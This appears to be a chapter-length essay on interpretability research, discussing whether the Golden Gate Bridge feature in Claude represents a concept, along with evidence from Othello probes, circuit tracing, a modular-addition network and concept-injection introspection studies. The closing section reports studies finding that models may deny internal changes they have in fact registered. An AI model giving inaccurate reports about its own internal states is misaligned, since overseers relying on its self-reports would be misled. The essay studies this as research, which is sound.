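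A sceptic can accept all the measurements and still deny that the feature represents anything. Text about the bridge has regularities, and any system that predicts it well will contain something that tracks them. Beckmann and Queloz discuss an analogy with climate models. Jet streams emerge in a climate model, and a suitable program could detect them in the model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

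They reply that Claude uses the feature, describing it as a lever that "the system actively exploits", and point to the effect of steering. But steering the feature at ten times its maximum doesn't show how much Claude relies on it at normal strengths. The reply is stronger for the addition feature, which had a high attribution while Claude was running normally.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, because nothing in the text connects the words to the things they are about. On their view, a feature found in a text-only model could link words about the Golden Gate Bridge to each other, but not to the bridge itself.

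The best evidence against a strong version of this objection comes from a small model trained on the board game Othello. Each move can flip many of the opponent's discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the model only on lists of moves, without the board or the rules. They left out every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, yet the model still predicted legal moves in those games. Probes could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations. When they changed a disc's colour as recorded in the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

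The model had therefore learned to track something that never appeared in the text. Critics can reply that Othello is an unusually favourable case. A list of moves determines the whole board, while no amount of writing about the Golden Gate Bridge determines everything about it. Beckmann and Queloz accept that such a small, closed world is a limited guide to the real one. They also report that the model seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because shortcuts were enough.

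The objection is weaker against Claude 3 Sonnet than against a text-only model, because Claude also takes in pictures, and light from the actual bridge produced the photographs that activate the feature. A critic might answer that a photograph is just more recorded data, and that Claude can't go to San Francisco to check its beliefs. Many people who have never been there still have the concept, but they have crossed other bridges and know what height and wind feel like. Whether a concept needs that kind of experience depends on what "connection to the world" means, and further measurements of the feature won't settle that.

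### The "so what?" objection

Even if Claude does have a concept of the bridge, researchers might not know how it recognises the bridge or uses what it knows. Critics of grandmother cells have made the same point about brains.

Thomas and French are willing to accept that grandmother cells exist, but ask, "so what?" They imagine a machine that measures a customer's health and then serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. A light on the machine turns red for pie, green for salad and so on. The light indicates the meal perfectly, but the machine would serve the same meals without it.

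A grandmother cell could be wired like this light, with no effect on behaviour. It could also be a bottleneck for nearly all information about grandmother on its way to speech and action, or one route among many. Thomas and French think the last is the most likely, in which case losing the cells would make little difference.

Their main evidence comes from recordings of 219 neurons in monkeys that were telling pictures of trees from other pictures. A program used the neurons' activity to identify which category a monkey had seen, and was right 83 percent of the time. Leaving out 57 neurons that responded to only one category did not make the program significantly less accurate, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both, with a preference for one, made it much less accurate. This shows that the program did not need the selective neurons. It is weaker evidence about the monkeys, because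 nobody removed any cells from their brains, and a brain may not use its neurons' activity as the program did.

Steering shows that the bridge feature's direction affects what Claude writes, unlike the light, which has no effect on the meal. It doesn't show whether Claude needs that direction to use what it knows about the bridge or can rely on others. Researchers could test this by turning the feature off and asking Claude which county lies at the north end of San Francisco's famous orange bridge. If Claude needs the direction, it should fail, while still answering similar questions about other bridges. If it can rely on others, its answer should hardly change. At least four other features are active on the bridge's name, so the second result seems more likely.

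Even a bottleneck wouldn't explain how recognition works. Barwich argues that the grandmother cell was a description used in place of a missing explanation. A cell could respond to one person because earlier cells combine edges into shapes and shapes into a face, or because the brain has learned to associate a face, a name and a voice that occur together. Recording the cell's responses may not distinguish these mechanisms. Similarly, Greek text about the bridge and photos of it activate the same feature halfway through Claude, but an SAE trained at that point doesn't show how the earlier layers produced that result.

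### From information to mechanism

Hu and colleagues first ask whether information is present, whether a system uses it and what part it plays. They then require researchers to show how the system's components depend on one another.

In an experiment on mice, researchers studied a region on each side of the brain that stays active while the animal waits to make a planned movement. When they briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Each side can therefore keep the plan going and restore it in the other. Recording either side alone, or silencing only one, would not have revealed this arrangement.

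Hu and colleagues don't discuss the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but their steps help to show how far the evidence for it goes:

| Step | What researchers need to show | Evidence for the bridge feature |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | The activity depends on the concept | Strong at high activations |
| The model uses it | Changing the information changes later computation as expected | Moderate, because the evidence comes from turning the feature up far beyond its normal range |
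| It has a known causal role | What operation the feature performs, as opposed to other operations that would have similar effects | Weak |
| The roles form a mechanism | How the feature depends on other components and affects them | Almost none |

The third row is weak because the steering results fit several possible roles for the feature. It might identify the bridge so that later layers can look up facts about it, mark the bridge as the topic of the conversation, or mainly make certain words more likely. These roles lead to different predictions. If the feature mainly lets Claude look up facts, turning it off should impair answers about where the bridge is, even when those answers contain no bridge-related words.

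Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test and don't expect researchers to take the steps in a fixed order. This matters for SAEs because their features are only one of several possible ways to divide up a model's activity. Researchers who study how components interact might find that a group of features, or a whole region of the activation space, explains the behaviour better than the single feature they started with.

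### Tracing an answer through the model

Templeton and colleagues came closer to showing a mechanism when they tested a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Getting from Bryant to Sacramento requires identifying his team or city, then the state, then its capital. The researchers set each active feature to zero and measured how much this lowered the probability Claude gave to "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

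The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th, so a researcher who read only the top of the list would have missed both. The researchers then changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still mattered most, followed by features for rivals and competitors, while those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. This control shows that the California feature's importance depended on the question and not just on the mention of Bryant.

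The result shows which features matter but not how they affect each other. Claude might go from Bryant to the Lakers, then to Los Angeles and California, or it might link Bryant to California directly. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for these connections. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" that Amodei uses as an example. A path like this allows a stronger prediction than a list of important features. If Claude uses "Texas" as an intermediate step, replacing it with "California" partway through should change the answer to Sacramento, even though the question still mentions Dallas.

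A trace explains how a model handles one prompt, and the model may handle another question of the same form differently. Any gaps or arbitrary divisions in the dictionary also affect the trace. Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". When they replaced "Albany" with a different wrong answer, some of the most important features concerned trivia questions or places in general. For some other prompts, they found mostly features for the words of the question or the answer, perhaps because the intermediate steps happened in layers they did not study.

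Removing part of a model can also make that part seem less important than it normally is. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers switched off attention heads in a language model, and later parts of the model partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input.

Researchers have got much further with very small models. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on sums that start again from 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network first memorised its training examples, and became accurate on sums it had not seen only after about 10,000 passes through them. Beckmann and Queloz explain that it had learned to represent each number as a turn around a circle with 113 positions. Turning 55 steps and then another 71 goes once around the circle and ends at position 13.

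The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this final position. The right answer, 13, scores 1, but its neighbours 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close to distinguish reliably. The network therefore repeats the sum on circles where each step is a larger turn. If each step is 20 times as large, for example, 14 scores only 0.44. The wrong answer 30 scores 0.998 on this circle, but only 0.59 on the first. The network adds up the scores from five circles, which gives the right answer a clearly higher total than the others.

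The researchers tested this account by removing the parts of the network that carry out the method, and then by removing everything else instead. They understand what the parts do and why the result is correct. Nobody can yet explain the bridge feature this fully. Beckmann and Queloz see the network as an example of their highest level of understanding, because it has replaced memorised sums with a principle. A sceptic could accept every detail of the mechanism and still deny that such a small network understands addition, so even if researchers fully understood a model, that would not settle whether the model itself understands anything.

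### Whether models notice an injected concept

Researchers could also ask a model what is going on inside it, if it had some access to its own activations. Templeton and colleagues saw a possible sign of such access when they held a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum activation. Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. But Claude could read what it had just written, so it could have objected to the words without detecting any change in its activations.

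Lindsey designed experiments in 2025 to avoid this problem. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, he told models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations. He then added a direction that stood for a concept on some trials and nothing on others. The models could sometimes detect the injection and name the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, identified a direction for text in capital letters. It reported an injected thought before the injection had affected its text in a way that could reveal the concept. Some other models did this too, but less often.

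The trials without an injection are essential, because a model that always answered yes would appear to detect every injection. Even a correct answer may be partly invented. For example, Claude's description of the injected thought as "overly intense" may have been an embellishment prompted by the question.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar question and strict grading rules. An answer counts as detection only if it reports noticing an injected thought, and as identification only if it also names the right concept. An answer that denies noticing anything but mentions the concept anyway counts as neither. Under these rules, Golden Gate Claude's constant talk about the bridge would not count as detecting the change.

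Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into an earlier part of the context of Qwen-32B, an open model, and then asked the model about them. It normally denied that anything had happened, and detected 0.3 percent of injections. After the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9 percent, with only a 0.6 percent increase in false positives. If the document had just made the model more willing to say yes, false positives should have risen far more.

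The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Perfectly identifying nine equally common concepts would take about 3.17 bits, roughly three times as much.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activations of the model's intermediate layers directly into predictions of the next word. These predictions showed clear signs that the model had detected the injection, but the signs grew weaker in the final layers. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no information about a change. The model's correct reports of an injection suggest that the later layers can use an injected direction to answer a question about the model's own activations, as well as to talk about the concept.
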